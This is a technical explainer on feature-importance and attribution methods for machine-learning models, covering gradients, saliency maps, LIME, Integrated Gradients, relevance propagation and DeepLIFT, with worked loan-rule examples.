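# Feature importance explanations: attribution, saliency and what feature weights mean

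## What a feature importance score is and why it has so many names

A feature importance explanation gives each input of a machine learning model a score for how much that input mattered. A bank might want these scores to see whether income or age contributed more to a loan refusal. A doctor might want one for every pixel of a scan. The methods for computing the scores differ a great deal, but the results go by the same few names. Some methods measure how fast the output changes as an input changes, some divide the output among the inputs, and others measure how much worse the model predicts without an input.

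The introduction to Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* dates the boom in this kind of research to around 2015, although statisticians have used linear regression since the early nineteenth century and read its coefficients as effects. Part of the demand comes from models that perform well for bad reasons. One of Molnar's examples is a whale detector that relied on quirks of the audio files instead of the recorded sounds, a problem that its performance on test data did not reveal.

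### Models, features, predictions and losses

A model is a rule, usually learned from data, that takes facts about a case and returns a prediction. Those facts are its features. In an example from a Rafalab textbook, a post office computer reads handwritten zip codes. The features are the pixels of a scanned digit, and the prediction is which digit it is. Training means fitting the rule to cases with known outcomes so that it can predict unknown ones.

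A prediction can also be a number, such as 0.7 for a 70 per cent chance that a borrower repays. The textbook chapter *Supervised Learning Foundations* defines the loss as a measure of how close a prediction comes to the actual value. Under squared error, a common choice, the prediction 0.7 has a loss of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the borrower repays and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if the borrower defaults. Computing a loss, unlike computing a prediction, requires the true outcome.

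The simplest model in wide use is linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results:

f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ

The numbers β₁ to βₚ are the coefficients, which Molnar, in *Linear Regression*, also calls feature weights. Each coefficient is a slope, giving the change in the prediction when its feature rises by one unit and the other features stay fixed. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a popular software library, this differs from the slope of a line drawn through a plot of one feature against the outcome, because the other features also vary in such a plot.

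A large coefficient does not by itself make a feature important. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a linear model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. An extra dollar in the second investment adds $10 to the prediction, compared with $1.05 for the first. But if someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the predicted capital and the second $10,000. The second investment is therefore more important for deciding where to put the next dollar, while the first is more important for explaining where the predicted capital comes from.

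### One prediction or a whole dataset

A local score concerns a single prediction, such as the answer one applicant received, while a global score concerns the model's behaviour across an entire dataset. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) distinguishes the two this way, as does most of the field.

Local and global scores can disagree about the same feature. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) gives the example of a feature that has a large coefficient in a linear model but a value near zero in one case. The local score, coefficient times value, is then also near zero, even though the feature matters a great deal over the whole dataset. Ranking the features of one case by the size of their local scores is therefore a poor way to find out which feature matters more in general.

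"Local" and "global" also have a second use. Ancona and colleagues call a method local if it describes the effect of tiny changes to an input, and global if it describes a feature's effect relative to a reference input. Both kinds give scores for a single prediction, so both are local in the usual sense.

### Three choices behind every score

Feature importance scores mainly explain either a model's output or its error. For a loan applicant, a score for the output shows whether income pushed the prediction up or down, while a score for the error shows whether income made the prediction more accurate. These can differ because a model can rely heavily on a feature that doesn't improve its accuracy. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that a definition of importance should consider how losing a feature affects predictive performance.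 This makes sense for choosing a model's features, but it is less helpful to an applicant who wants to know which features led to a refusal, since nobody may ever learn whether that applicant would have repaid.

Methods also differ in what they compare the input with. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual references: an input of all zeros, the population average, samples from the training data, or something suited to the type of input, such as a blurred copy of an image or a paraphrase of a sentence. An all-zero reference is often less neutral than it looks. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) considers methods that multiply a pixel's value by a slope. If zero encodes black, such a method can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however well the model recognises the ball.

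The remaining choice is how to take a feature away. Most models cannot run with a blank in place of an input, so something has to fill the gap. Covert and colleagues found 26 methods that work by simulating removal, and the methods do it in many ways. Some overwrite the feature with zero or with grey pixels, some blur it, some draw replacement values from the data, and some train a new model that never had the feature. Covert and colleagues argue that blurring does not fully remove anything, because large shapes such as mountains survive it. Two methods can even share a general procedure and still part company here: in the experiments of *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, replacing a feature without regard to the other features and replacing it with values that fit them produced different rankings. (Methods based on slopes remove nothing. They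 compare the input with a copy that differs from it by a hair.)

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they want studies to report those assumptions along with the scores. Naming the type of score is not enough to replace that report.

### The names

| Name | Where it came from | What people now apply it to |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Statistics and predictive modelling | Rise in error without a feature; size of a coefficient; a pixel's influence on a class |
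| Attribution | Research on explaining single predictions | Shares of an output; slopes; coefficients of a simple stand-in model |
| Saliency | Vision science | Where human eyes go first; slopes for pixels; pixels' shares of an output |
| Relevance | Feature selection in statistics and machine learning | Statistical dependence; amounts passed backwards through a neural network; local scores of any kind |
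| Contribution | Cooperative game theory | Shares of an output; coefficient times value |
| Sensitivity | Sensitivity analysis of mathematical models | Slopes; also a formal requirement on attribution methods |
| Weight | Regression and neural networks | Regression coefficients; coefficients of a stand-in model; attention weights in language models |

"Saliency" has moved furthest from its original meaning. Vision scientists used it for whatever in a scene draws the human eye, and they check their saliency maps against recordings of eye movements. Researchers then borrowed the term for neural networks, where the bright pixels in a saliency map are the result of a calculation on the network's output. An image classifier has no gaze, but the name can lead people to say that the map shows where the network is "looking".

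One quantity can have several names. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced the slope of a classifier's output with respect to each pixel as a way to explain images, and called it "image-specific class saliency". Smilkov and colleagues call it a sensitivity map, and Molnar, in his chapter *Saliency Maps*, prefers "Vanilla Gradient". Molnar also lists seven names for the wider family of pixel methods. The properties of scores can also have several names. Ancona and colleagues note that the requirement that scores add up to the model's output minus its output at the reference input is called "completeness" in one paper, "summation to delta" in another and "efficiency" in game theory.

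The opposite problem, one name for several quantities, is worse because it can make two correct results appear to contradict each other. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a geoscience paper, gives the example of the function sin(X₁) + cos(X₂). At X₁ = X₂ = 0, the slope is 1 in X₁ and 0 in X₂, so X₁ is the important feature if importance means sensitivity. But sin(0) is 0 and cos(0) is 1, so X₂ contributes the entire output of 1 and is the important feature if importance means contribution. The two quantities also have different units, since sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input and contribution in units of output.

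Scores for whole datasets also depend on how importance is defined. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes an outcome that depends on the interaction of two variables, Z and W, while a third variable, Q, only correlates with Z, with correlation ρ. Marginal importance, which is how well a variable predicts the outcome on its own, is zero for all three. Conditional importance, which is what a variable adds when the others are already known, is 1 − ρ² for Z, 1 for W and 0 for Q. With ρ = 0.8, Z gets 0.36. Shapley importance, which divides shared information among the variables that carry it, can give Q some credit. Structural importance records only whether the outcome requires a variable, so it picks out Z and W. Each score is correct under its own definition, but they differ on whether Q matters. A clinic that cannot afford to measure Z could still use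 Q as a partial substitute.

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes definitions of feature importance by what a score of zero would mean. It might mean that the feature has no statistical association with the outcome, or none beyond what the other features carry. It might also mean that the best available model predicts equally well without the feature, that the fitted function never changes with it, or that intervening on it in the world would not change the outcome. Separate literatures on feature selection, prediction, explainable AI and causal inference developed these ideas for their own purposes. *Null importance* argues that the differences between the definitions often matter more than the differences between the algorithms that estimate them.

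The word "weight" can mislead because it refers to different things. In a linear regression, each weight belongs to one feature and is easy to interpret. Some methods fit a small linear model to imitate a complicated one near a single input, and the weights belong to the small model. A language model's attention weights are numbers it computes afresh for each text as it combines information from different words.

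It helps to call all these numbers scores and to use "attribution" only for a list of local scores, one for each feature of an input. A saliency map is then an attribution for an image, drawn as a picture.

### Two loan rules

For example, a lender might look at two yes/no features. The first, x₁, is 1 if the applicant has a steady income and 0 otherwise. The second, x₂, is 1 if the applicant has a guarantor, someone who promises to pay if the applicant cannot, and 0 otherwise. The output f is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.

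Under the OR rule, the lender approves anyone who has either, so f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. Subtracting the product keeps an applicant who has both from scoring 2. Under the AND rule, the lender approves only applicants who have both, so f = x₁x₂.

| Income x₁ | Guarantor x₂ | OR rule | AND rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The applicant has both, so the input is (1,1). The reference is an applicant with neither, (0,0). Under either rule, the output rises by 1, from 0 for the reference to 1 for the applicant.

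The simplest score removes one feature at a time. Set the feature to its reference value, leave everything else alone, and subtract the new output from the old one:

score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i set to its reference value)

Testing features one at a time takes little compute. A model with 20 features needs 20 extra runs, while trying every combination of present and absent features would take more than a million.

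Under OR, removing the income leaves (0,1), which the lender still approves, so the income's score is 1 − 1 = 0. The guarantor's score is also 0, for the same reason. Under AND, removing either one leads to a refusal, so each scores 1 − 0 = 1. The scores sum to 0 under OR and 2 under AND, although the output changed by 1 under both.

Each score correctly describes what would happen if the applicant lost that one feature and kept the other. Under OR, either feature is enough for approval, so losing one changes nothing. Under AND, approval requires both, so each gets credit for the whole approval. As Covert and colleagues put it, removing features individually neglects the interactions between them. The zeros under OR don't mean that the lender ignores income and guarantors, which are the only things it looks at. In the terms of Raskutti and colleagues, the function depends on both features,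 even though removing either one alone has no effect.

The AND rule also shows how much a score depends on the three choices, even when the rule and the applicant stay the same. The income's score was 1. If the lender instead explains the error, counting 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and this applicant later defaults, the score is −1, because removing the income would have corrected the wrong decision to approve. If the lender explains the output but the reference is an applicant with a steady income and no guarantor, the score is 0, because setting the income to its reference value changes nothing. If the lender removes the income by drawing a replacement at random from a population in which half the people have a steady income, the average output is one half, and so is the score.

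Researchers have devised many other scores, and most belong to one of these kinds:

- A gradient is the slope of the output in one feature at the given input.
- A local surrogate coefficient is the slope in a simple model fitted to imitate the original near one input.
- A Shapley value is a feature's share of the output, averaged over the orders in which the features could arrive.
- An Integrated Gradients score is a share of the output too, built from the slopes met on the way from the reference to the input.
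- Permutation importance is the rise in error when someone shuffles one feature's values across the dataset.
- Leave-one-feature-out importance is the rise in error after retraining the model without the feature.
- An attention weight is a number inside a language model that sets how much one token (a word or piece of a word) draws on another.

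## Sensitivity: gradients, saliency maps and local linear models

Sensitivity is how much a model's output changes per small change in one feature. To measure it, raise feature i by a small amount h, leave the other features alone, and divide the change in the output by h:

sensitivity to feature i ≈ [f(x with xᵢ raised by h) − f(x)] / h

As h shrinks, this ratio approaches the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, the slope of the output with respect to that feature. The gradient is the list of these slopes for all the features. In a linear model, the slopes are the coefficients and are the same for every input. In other models they vary, so the gradient at one input describes the model only very near that input.

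Under the OR rule, f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, the slope is 1 − x₂ in income and 1 − x₁ in the guarantor. Under the AND rule, f = x₁x₂, the slopes are x₂ and x₁. For the applicant who has both, the gradient is therefore (0,0) under OR and (1,1) under AND.

An applicant either has a guarantor or doesn't, so the slopes depend on the formula used to extend the rule to fractions. The formula x₁²x₂² gives the same decision as AND for all four possible applicants, but its gradient at (1,1) is (2,2). A neural network trained only on zeros and ones has the same problem, since its slopes depend on its outputs for fractional inputs, which it will never receive.

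### From slopes to a saliency map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on the score for a class, such as "dog". They began with a case where the ranking is easy. If the score is linear in the pixels, S(I) = w·I + b, then the size of each weight in w shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network's score isn't linear, but near a particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

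S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the gradient of S at I₀

To compute a saliency map, the method runs the image through the network and takes the raw class score, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule backwards through the layers, which gives the slopes for all the pixels in one pass. The method drops any minus signs and, because a colour pixel has three slopes (for red, green and blue), keeps the largest for each pixel. It then arranges the results in the shape of the image. For their published maps, Simonyan and colleagues averaged the results for ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph.

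A bright pixel in the map is one where a small change would affect the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and they used the maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner, but their network was trained only on image labels, without object locations. The result also depended on a colour segmentation program, which extended the bright areas to the rest of the object. This is decent evidence that large slopes tend to fall on objects, but much weaker evidence that the network recognises an object by those particular pixels.

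Some of what a reader sees in a saliency map comes from plotting choices. Smilkov and colleagues point out that slopes are positive for a white ball on a dark background and negative for a dark ball on a bright one, which is a reason to drop the signs. For handwritten digits that are always white, the signs are worth keeping. A few pixels also tend to have much larger slopes than the others, and unless the colour scale caps them, the rest of the map can look almost black.

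### Saturation

The OR rule shows the best-known weakness of gradients, saturation, where a feature has a strong effect overall but the output is flat near the input being explained. The applicant's income and guarantor secured the approval, but both have a slope of zero.

Removing either feature completely also gave a score of zero, so the tiny step isn't the cause. The output changes only when both features are removed. At the reference (0,0), the OR gradient is (1,1). AND is the reverse, with a gradient of (1,1) for the applicant and (0,0) at the reference.

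Classifiers can also saturate because they are confident. If a model turns a raw score into a probability p with the usual S-shaped logistic curve, the curve multiplies every slope by p(1 − p). That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999, so the most confident predictions have the flattest slopes. Using the raw score, as Simonyan and colleagues did, avoids this problem but doesn't fix the saturation in OR.

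A common remedy is to bring back a reference input. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced a version of DeepLIFT that passes differences from a reference back through the network. This method works even where the gradient is zero. Integrated Gradients also uses a reference.

### Variants of the gradient

**Gradient times input** multiplies each slope by the feature's value, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input became zero. The product therefore estimates contribution, like the $105,000 in the investment example. It doesn't fix saturation, because a slope of zero still gives a product of zero. The maps look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph, because a black-and-white edge in the image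 can produce an edge in the map even if the slopes have none.

**SmoothGrad** is Smilkov and colleagues' answer to speckled maps. They suspected that slopes jump around at scales too small to matter. To check, they moved an image by a step too small for a person to notice. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the slopes for a single pixel changed a great deal. SmoothGrad therefore adds random noise to the image n times and averages the maps:

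SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × the sum of the gradients at x + noise

Adding noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range made the maps look better, and using more than 50 samples made little further visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye because there was no correct map to compare them with. They accept that the scattered pixels could be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would hide part of how the network decides.

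The noise can also push pixels outside the range that an image allows. *AdaptGrad* (2024) finds that this adds further noise to almost every SmoothGrad map, with a share as high as 12.6 per cent. The OR rule shows the same problem on a small scale. Symmetric noise around (1,1) leaves the average slope at zero, because the slopes at impossible values above 1 cancel the slopes at values below 1. If x₂ instead varies evenly between 0.8 and 1, the average slope in income is 0.1.

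**Guided backpropagation** changes the backward pass. Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Ordinary backpropagation sends a signal back through a ReLU only if the unit's input was positive. An earlier method, the deconvolutional network, sends the signal back only if the signal itself is positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, required both. They wanted to see which parts of an image activate a given unit, and the earlier method gave no recognisable picture for the higher layers of their network. Guided backpropagation gave sharp pictures, though they note that it doesn't compute a true gradient.

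The difference between guided backpropagation and the true gradient matters even for a lender's OR rule, which can be written as a small network, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). At (1,1) the contributions of the two units to the gradient cancel, so the true gradient is (0,0). Guided backpropagation discards the negative signal from the second unit and returns (1,1). It also returns (1,1) for AND, written as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), so it gives the two rules the same score. The network 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) makes the same OR decisions as the first, but guided backpropagation returns (0,0) for it, so the score depends on how the network is built as well as on what it computes.

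*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) goes further and argues that guided backpropagation essentially recovers part of the image, regardless of the network's decision. That would explain why its maps look so good. (One common check is to randomise a network's weights and see whether the map changes.)

**Grad-CAM** began with a related complaint. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, noticed that for a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same picture for "cat" as for "dog". Their method works with the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of small grids. Each grid Aᵏ records how strongly one internal feature is active at each place in the image. Grad-CAM finds the slope of the class score in every cell of a grid, averages those slopes to get a weight αₖ, and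 combines the grids:

map = ReLU(α₁A¹ + α₂A² + …)

The final ReLU keeps only the places that count in favour of the class. On the VGG-16 network the grids are 14 by 14 cells, so the coarse map has to be enlarged to cover the photograph. The method located objects somewhat better than Simonyan and colleagues' method did on the same network, with an error of 56.5 per cent against 61.1 per cent when each had a single guess. However, the score at a pixel is no longer the slope with respect to that pixel. Selvaraju and colleagues also multiply the map by guided backpropagation to recover fine detail such as a cat's stripes, but the doubts about guided backpropagation then apply to that detail.

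### LIME

All these methods need access to the inside of the network. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, only needs to be able to run the model. It computes local surrogate coefficients in five steps:

1. Describe the input as a list of parts that can be on or off. For a text these are words, and for an image they are patches that can be greyed out.
2. Make many copies of the input with random parts switched off.
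3. Run the model on each copy.
4. Give each copy z a weight for its closeness to the original x, exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Fit a linear model to the outputs by minimising the weighted squared error, using only a few parts, and report its coefficients.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was 94 per cent accurate on held-out posts, but for one post LIME gave high scores to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, 99 per cent of them in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that could not have been found from its accuracy alone.

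"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, also describes where the method fails. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of patches can explain the label, because the tone covers the whole image. And if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no linear model will fit it well. Users can at least measure how poor the fit is on the sampled copies.

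### LIME on the loan rules

Two yes/no features allow only four possible applicants, so LIME can use them all. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes LIME's default weights for tabular data, which depend on how many features differ from the input. The applicant at (1,1) gets weight 1, those at (1,0) and (0,1) get a smaller weight w, and the one at (0,0) gets w².

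The income coefficient is then an average of income's effect for people with a guarantor, weighted by 1/(1 + w), and its effect for people without one, weighted by w/(1 + w). Under OR, the first effect is 0 and the second is 1, and under AND these values are swapped. The guarantor's coefficient is the same by symmetry.

| Neighbourhood | w | Each coefficient under OR | Each coefficient under AND |
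|---|---|---|---|
| All four points weigh the same | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LIME's default width for two features | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Narrow | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| The weight on distant points vanishes | → 0 | 0 | 1 |

With equal weights, LIME gives both rules the same coefficients. As the weight on (0,0) vanishes, the coefficients approach the gradient, including its zeros under OR. The equal-weight coefficients describe a feature's average effect over all four applicants, while those at the other end of the table describe its effect for people very much like this one. Both are correct, but a report of "income: 0.42" doesn't show which it is closer to. This is why Sarpong and Commey treat the neighbourhood as one of the assumptions behind a score.

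With equal weights, the linear model's output is also off by 1/4 for every applicant, and under OR it gives the approved applicant an output of 1.25.

### When LIME recovers a slope

LIME does not need access to a model's internals, but its coefficients can misrepresent the gradient even when the model is linear. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that, for a linear model, a slightly simplified LIME gives each feature a coefficient proportional to its slope, and about zero if the model ignores the feature. But the constant of proportionality differs between features. For f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other features that the model ignores, LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two slopes are equally steep. Changing the kernel width from 1 to 0.53 removed the second feature from the explanation.

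The cause is that LIME sorts each numerical feature into bins, by default four, and its linear model sees only whether a copy falls in the same bin as the input. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg work out what this means when the neighbourhood is very wide. With p bins, the coefficient of feature j is

p/(p − 1) × (average output when feature j is in the input's bin − average output overall)

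This is a comparison of averages, and its sign can differ from the slope's. Suppose that a higher income always raises an applicant's chances. Someone in the lowest income bin will still get a negative coefficient for income, because people in that bin do worse than average. The coefficient means that having a low income counts against the applicant, but a reader who mistakes it for a slope would conclude that earning more lowers the applicant's chances. Binning also gives the same explanation to any two applicants who fall in the same bins, while a small raise that moves an applicant into a different bin can change the explanation completely.

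*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that without bins, LIME recovers a linear model's coefficients exactly, given enough samples. There is no such guarantee for curved models, and *s-LIME* (2022) shows that the weights on the samples can produce an estimate far from the true gradient. For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that when the model is smooth, a patch's coefficient resembles the sum of its pixels' Integrated Gradients scores, which makes it closer to a contribution.

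### Many methods, one recipe

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that eight popular methods all fit a linear model near the input. They differ in which nearby inputs they use and in whether the linear model has to match the original model's outputs or its slopes. Besides the methods above, the eight include C-LIME, which adds random noise to the input instead of switching parts of it off; KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values; and occlusion, which removes one feature at a time.

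| Method | Nearby inputs | What the fit matches | Score for a linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Vanishingly small noise | Slopes | Coefficient |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise | Slopes | Coefficient |
| C-LIME | Random noise | Outputs | Coefficient |
| Gradient times input | Input scaled by almost 1 | Slopes | Coefficient × value |
| Integrated Gradients | Input scaled by 0 to 1 | Slopes | Coefficient × value |
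| LIME | Features kept or zeroed, closer copies weigh more | Outputs | Coefficient × value |
| KernelSHAP | Features kept or zeroed, Shapley weights | Outputs | Coefficient × value |
| Occlusion | One feature zeroed at a time | Changes in output | Coefficient × value |

In the investment example, the top three methods would return 1.05 and 10, and the other five would return $105,000 and $10,000. LIME is in the lower group because Han and colleagues study the version that sets features to zero and does not bin them. They found the same split when they explained a neural network that predicts life expectancy. Gradients and SmoothGrad gave similar scores, and so did the five methods in the lower group.

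They then tested how well the methods identified unimportant features. The results depended largely on how the test altered those features. The lower group did best when the test replaced them with zeros, while gradients and SmoothGrad did best when it added noise to them.

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as the best linear model's worst error over all inputs. Under OR, the narrowest version of LIME fits a model that always outputs 1. That model is right for the three applicants who have an income, a guarantor or both, and wrong for the one who has neither.

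Their advice for continuous data is to choose methods that recover a linear model's coefficients, which favours the top three rows. That makes sense for someone who wants slopes, but someone who wants to know where the predicted capital comes from would consider the other five correct. Guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT don't fit the recipe.

### What a slope is good for

A gradient lets us estimate how much a model's output will change when its features change by small amounts. The estimate is the sum of each feature's change multiplied by its slope. A developer can use this to find which pixels most affect a classifier's output when changed slightly, and an investor can use it to decide where to put the next dollar.

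Ranking features by slope is risky because slopes depend on units. If a bank starts recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the slope for income becomes a thousand times larger, even though every prediction stays the same. Comparing slopes between pixels is reasonable because pixels share a unit, but comparing the slopes for income and age requires deciding how many dollars correspond to a year of age.

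A gradient also gives no indication of how far it holds. For an applicant with neither feature, the OR gradient of (1,1) suggests that gaining both would raise the output by 2, but the output actually rises by 1. For an applicant with both, the gradient suggests that losing both would change nothing, but the applicant would lose the loan. Someone who already knows that the model is nearly linear can safely extrapolate from its slopes, but *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that without an assumption of this kind about the model, common local explanations are not informative about its behaviour.

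## Contribution: dividing an output among its features

Under the OR rule, both features helped the applicant get the loan, yet both have a slope of zero. A contribution score avoids this problem by comparing the applicant with a reference, which is a larger change than a slope measures. It subtracts the reference's output from the applicant's and gives each feature a share of the difference.

### Completeness and the reference

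Write x for the input and x′ for the reference. A list of scores φ₁ to φₚ has the property of completeness if the scores add up to the whole difference:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − f(x′)

The obvious way to divide a linear model's output is to give each feature a share equal to its coefficient times the difference between its value and its reference value. The investor with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second gets shares of $105,000 and $10,000 if the reference is someone who invested nothing. If the reference is someone with $90,000 and $2,000, the shares are $10,500 and −$10,000. These add up to $500, which is how much higher the investor's predicted capital is than the reference's, and the second investment reduces that difference. So one list of scores can't be complete for every reference.

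Completeness matters most when people use the output as an amount. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a model that estimates insurance premiums. But completeness is a weak requirement, because many different sets of scores satisfy it. If an approved applicant's output rose from 0 to 1, the scores for two features could be 1 and 0, 1/2 and 1/2, or 10 and −9.

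Completeness can also shrink a feature's score for reasons unrelated to that feature. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* describes a model that turns x₁ + x₂ into a probability with the logistic curve. At the reference (0,0), the output is 0.5. If x₁ is 50 and x₂ is 0, the output is almost 1 and x₁ gets a score of 0.5. If both are 100, the output is still almost 1, and each gets 0.25. The score of x₁ halves even though its value has doubled, because the same 0.5 is now divided between two features. Dividing x₁ + x₂ instead of the probability avoids this.

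Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference with an output near zero and no signal of its own, such as a black image for an object classifier. A near-zero output isn't enough, since someone could tamper with a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero, and traces of the tampering could then appear in the attribution. *Learning Important Features* recommends asking what one wants to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, it used either the usual frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence. When no single reference stands out, methods such as Expected Gradients and DeepSHAP use a distribution of references, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains.

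### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages the slopes between the reference and the input. It moves in a straight line from x′ to x, so that after a fraction α of the distance it has reached the point x′ + α(x − x′). At each tiny step, the change in the output is the sum of every feature's slope times that feature's movement. The method credits each feature with its own term in this sum and adds up the credits over the whole line:

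score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

A feature's score is the distance the feature moved, multiplied by the average slope of the output with respect to that feature along the way. The scores are complete because the small changes in the output add up to the total change.

For the loan applicant, the line from (0,0) to (1,1) runs through the points (α, α). The slope in income there is 1 − α under OR and α under AND, and both average 1/2 along the line. The guarantor's slopes are the same, so each feature scores 1/2 under both rules. These scores sum to 1, as they should, while removing one feature at a time gave scores that summed to 0 under OR and 2 under AND. But the removal scores distinguished the two rules, whereas these don't show whether the applicant needed both features or only one.

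If the reference is (0,1), an applicant with a guarantor and no steady income, the guarantor feature doesn't change, so it scores 0. Under AND, the slope in income is 1 all along the line, so income gets the full score of 1. Under OR, income also scores 0, because the lender would have approved the reference applicant too.

Like gradients, these scores depend on how a formula treats fractional inputs. Writing AND as x₁²x₂ changes the scores to 2/3 for income and 1/3 for the guarantor. This matters less for images, because the line from a black reference passes through darker versions of the same photograph.

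In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the correct total, although a translation model needed up to 1,000. Completeness is a useful check, because if the sum misses the total, the program needs more points.

The method has helped to find real faults. In a network that predicts how molecules behave, several atoms received identical scores even though they were bonded to different neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues then found from the network's design that it did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms. This case is particularly good evidence because they could confirm the fault without relying on the scores. In a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, the scores showed that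 the name "charles" counted towards a yes/no answer.

Sundararajan and colleagues justify Integrated Gradients mainly with axioms, which are properties that any attribution should have, because they had found no experiment that could separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model. The sensitivity axiom requires that if the input and the reference differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. Gradients fail this test because of saturation. Another axiom, implementation invariance, requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores. Integrated Gradients satisfies both axioms.

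### Passing the output back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes a network's output over the units of the last hidden layer, then over the layer before, and so on down to the pixels. The total must stay the same in every layer. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) point out that this conservation rule is too loose on its own. For a simple linear classifier, they construct a division that keeps the total but gives every feature's share the same sign as the output, so no feature could count against the decision.

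A better rule splits a unit's relevance in proportion to what each unit below supplied to it. If unit i has activation aᵢ, and the connection from i to k has weight wᵢₖ, then

relevance passed from k to i = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / (sum of aₕwₕₖ over all units h that feed k)

In the OR network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the first unit outputs 2 for the applicant and the second outputs 1, which the network subtracts to get 1. The units' relevances are therefore 2 and −1. Each unit splits its relevance equally between income and guarantor, so each feature gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

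This calculation ignored the constant −1 inside the second unit. If the constant is included in the split, the unit passes −1 to each feature and +1 to the constant, and each feature ends up with 1 − 1 = 0. Gradient times input gives the same scores, which fits the result in *Learning Important Features* that the original propagation rules amount to gradient times input, up to a scaling factor. In the other OR network, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), the hidden unit outputs 0 for this applicant, so the version without constants has to divide by zero. Bach and colleagues say that the formula needs adapting for such cases. They present relevance propagation as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy, so a report that names only "relevance propagation" doesn't specify which scores it used.

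DeepLIFT, the method in *Learning Important Features*, runs the network on both the input and a reference and records how much each unit changes. It then gives each connection a multiplier, the contribution to the change in output per unit of change in input. Multipliers combine by a chain rule, as slopes do in backpropagation. DeepLIFT multiplies them along each route through the network and adds up the results. For a ReLU, the basic "Rescale" rule sets the multiplier to the change in output divided by the change in input. In the AND network ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the unit's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/2 and each feature scores 1/2. The rule also gives each feature 1/2 in both OR networks, and it takes only one backward pass, compared with dozens for Integrated Gradients.

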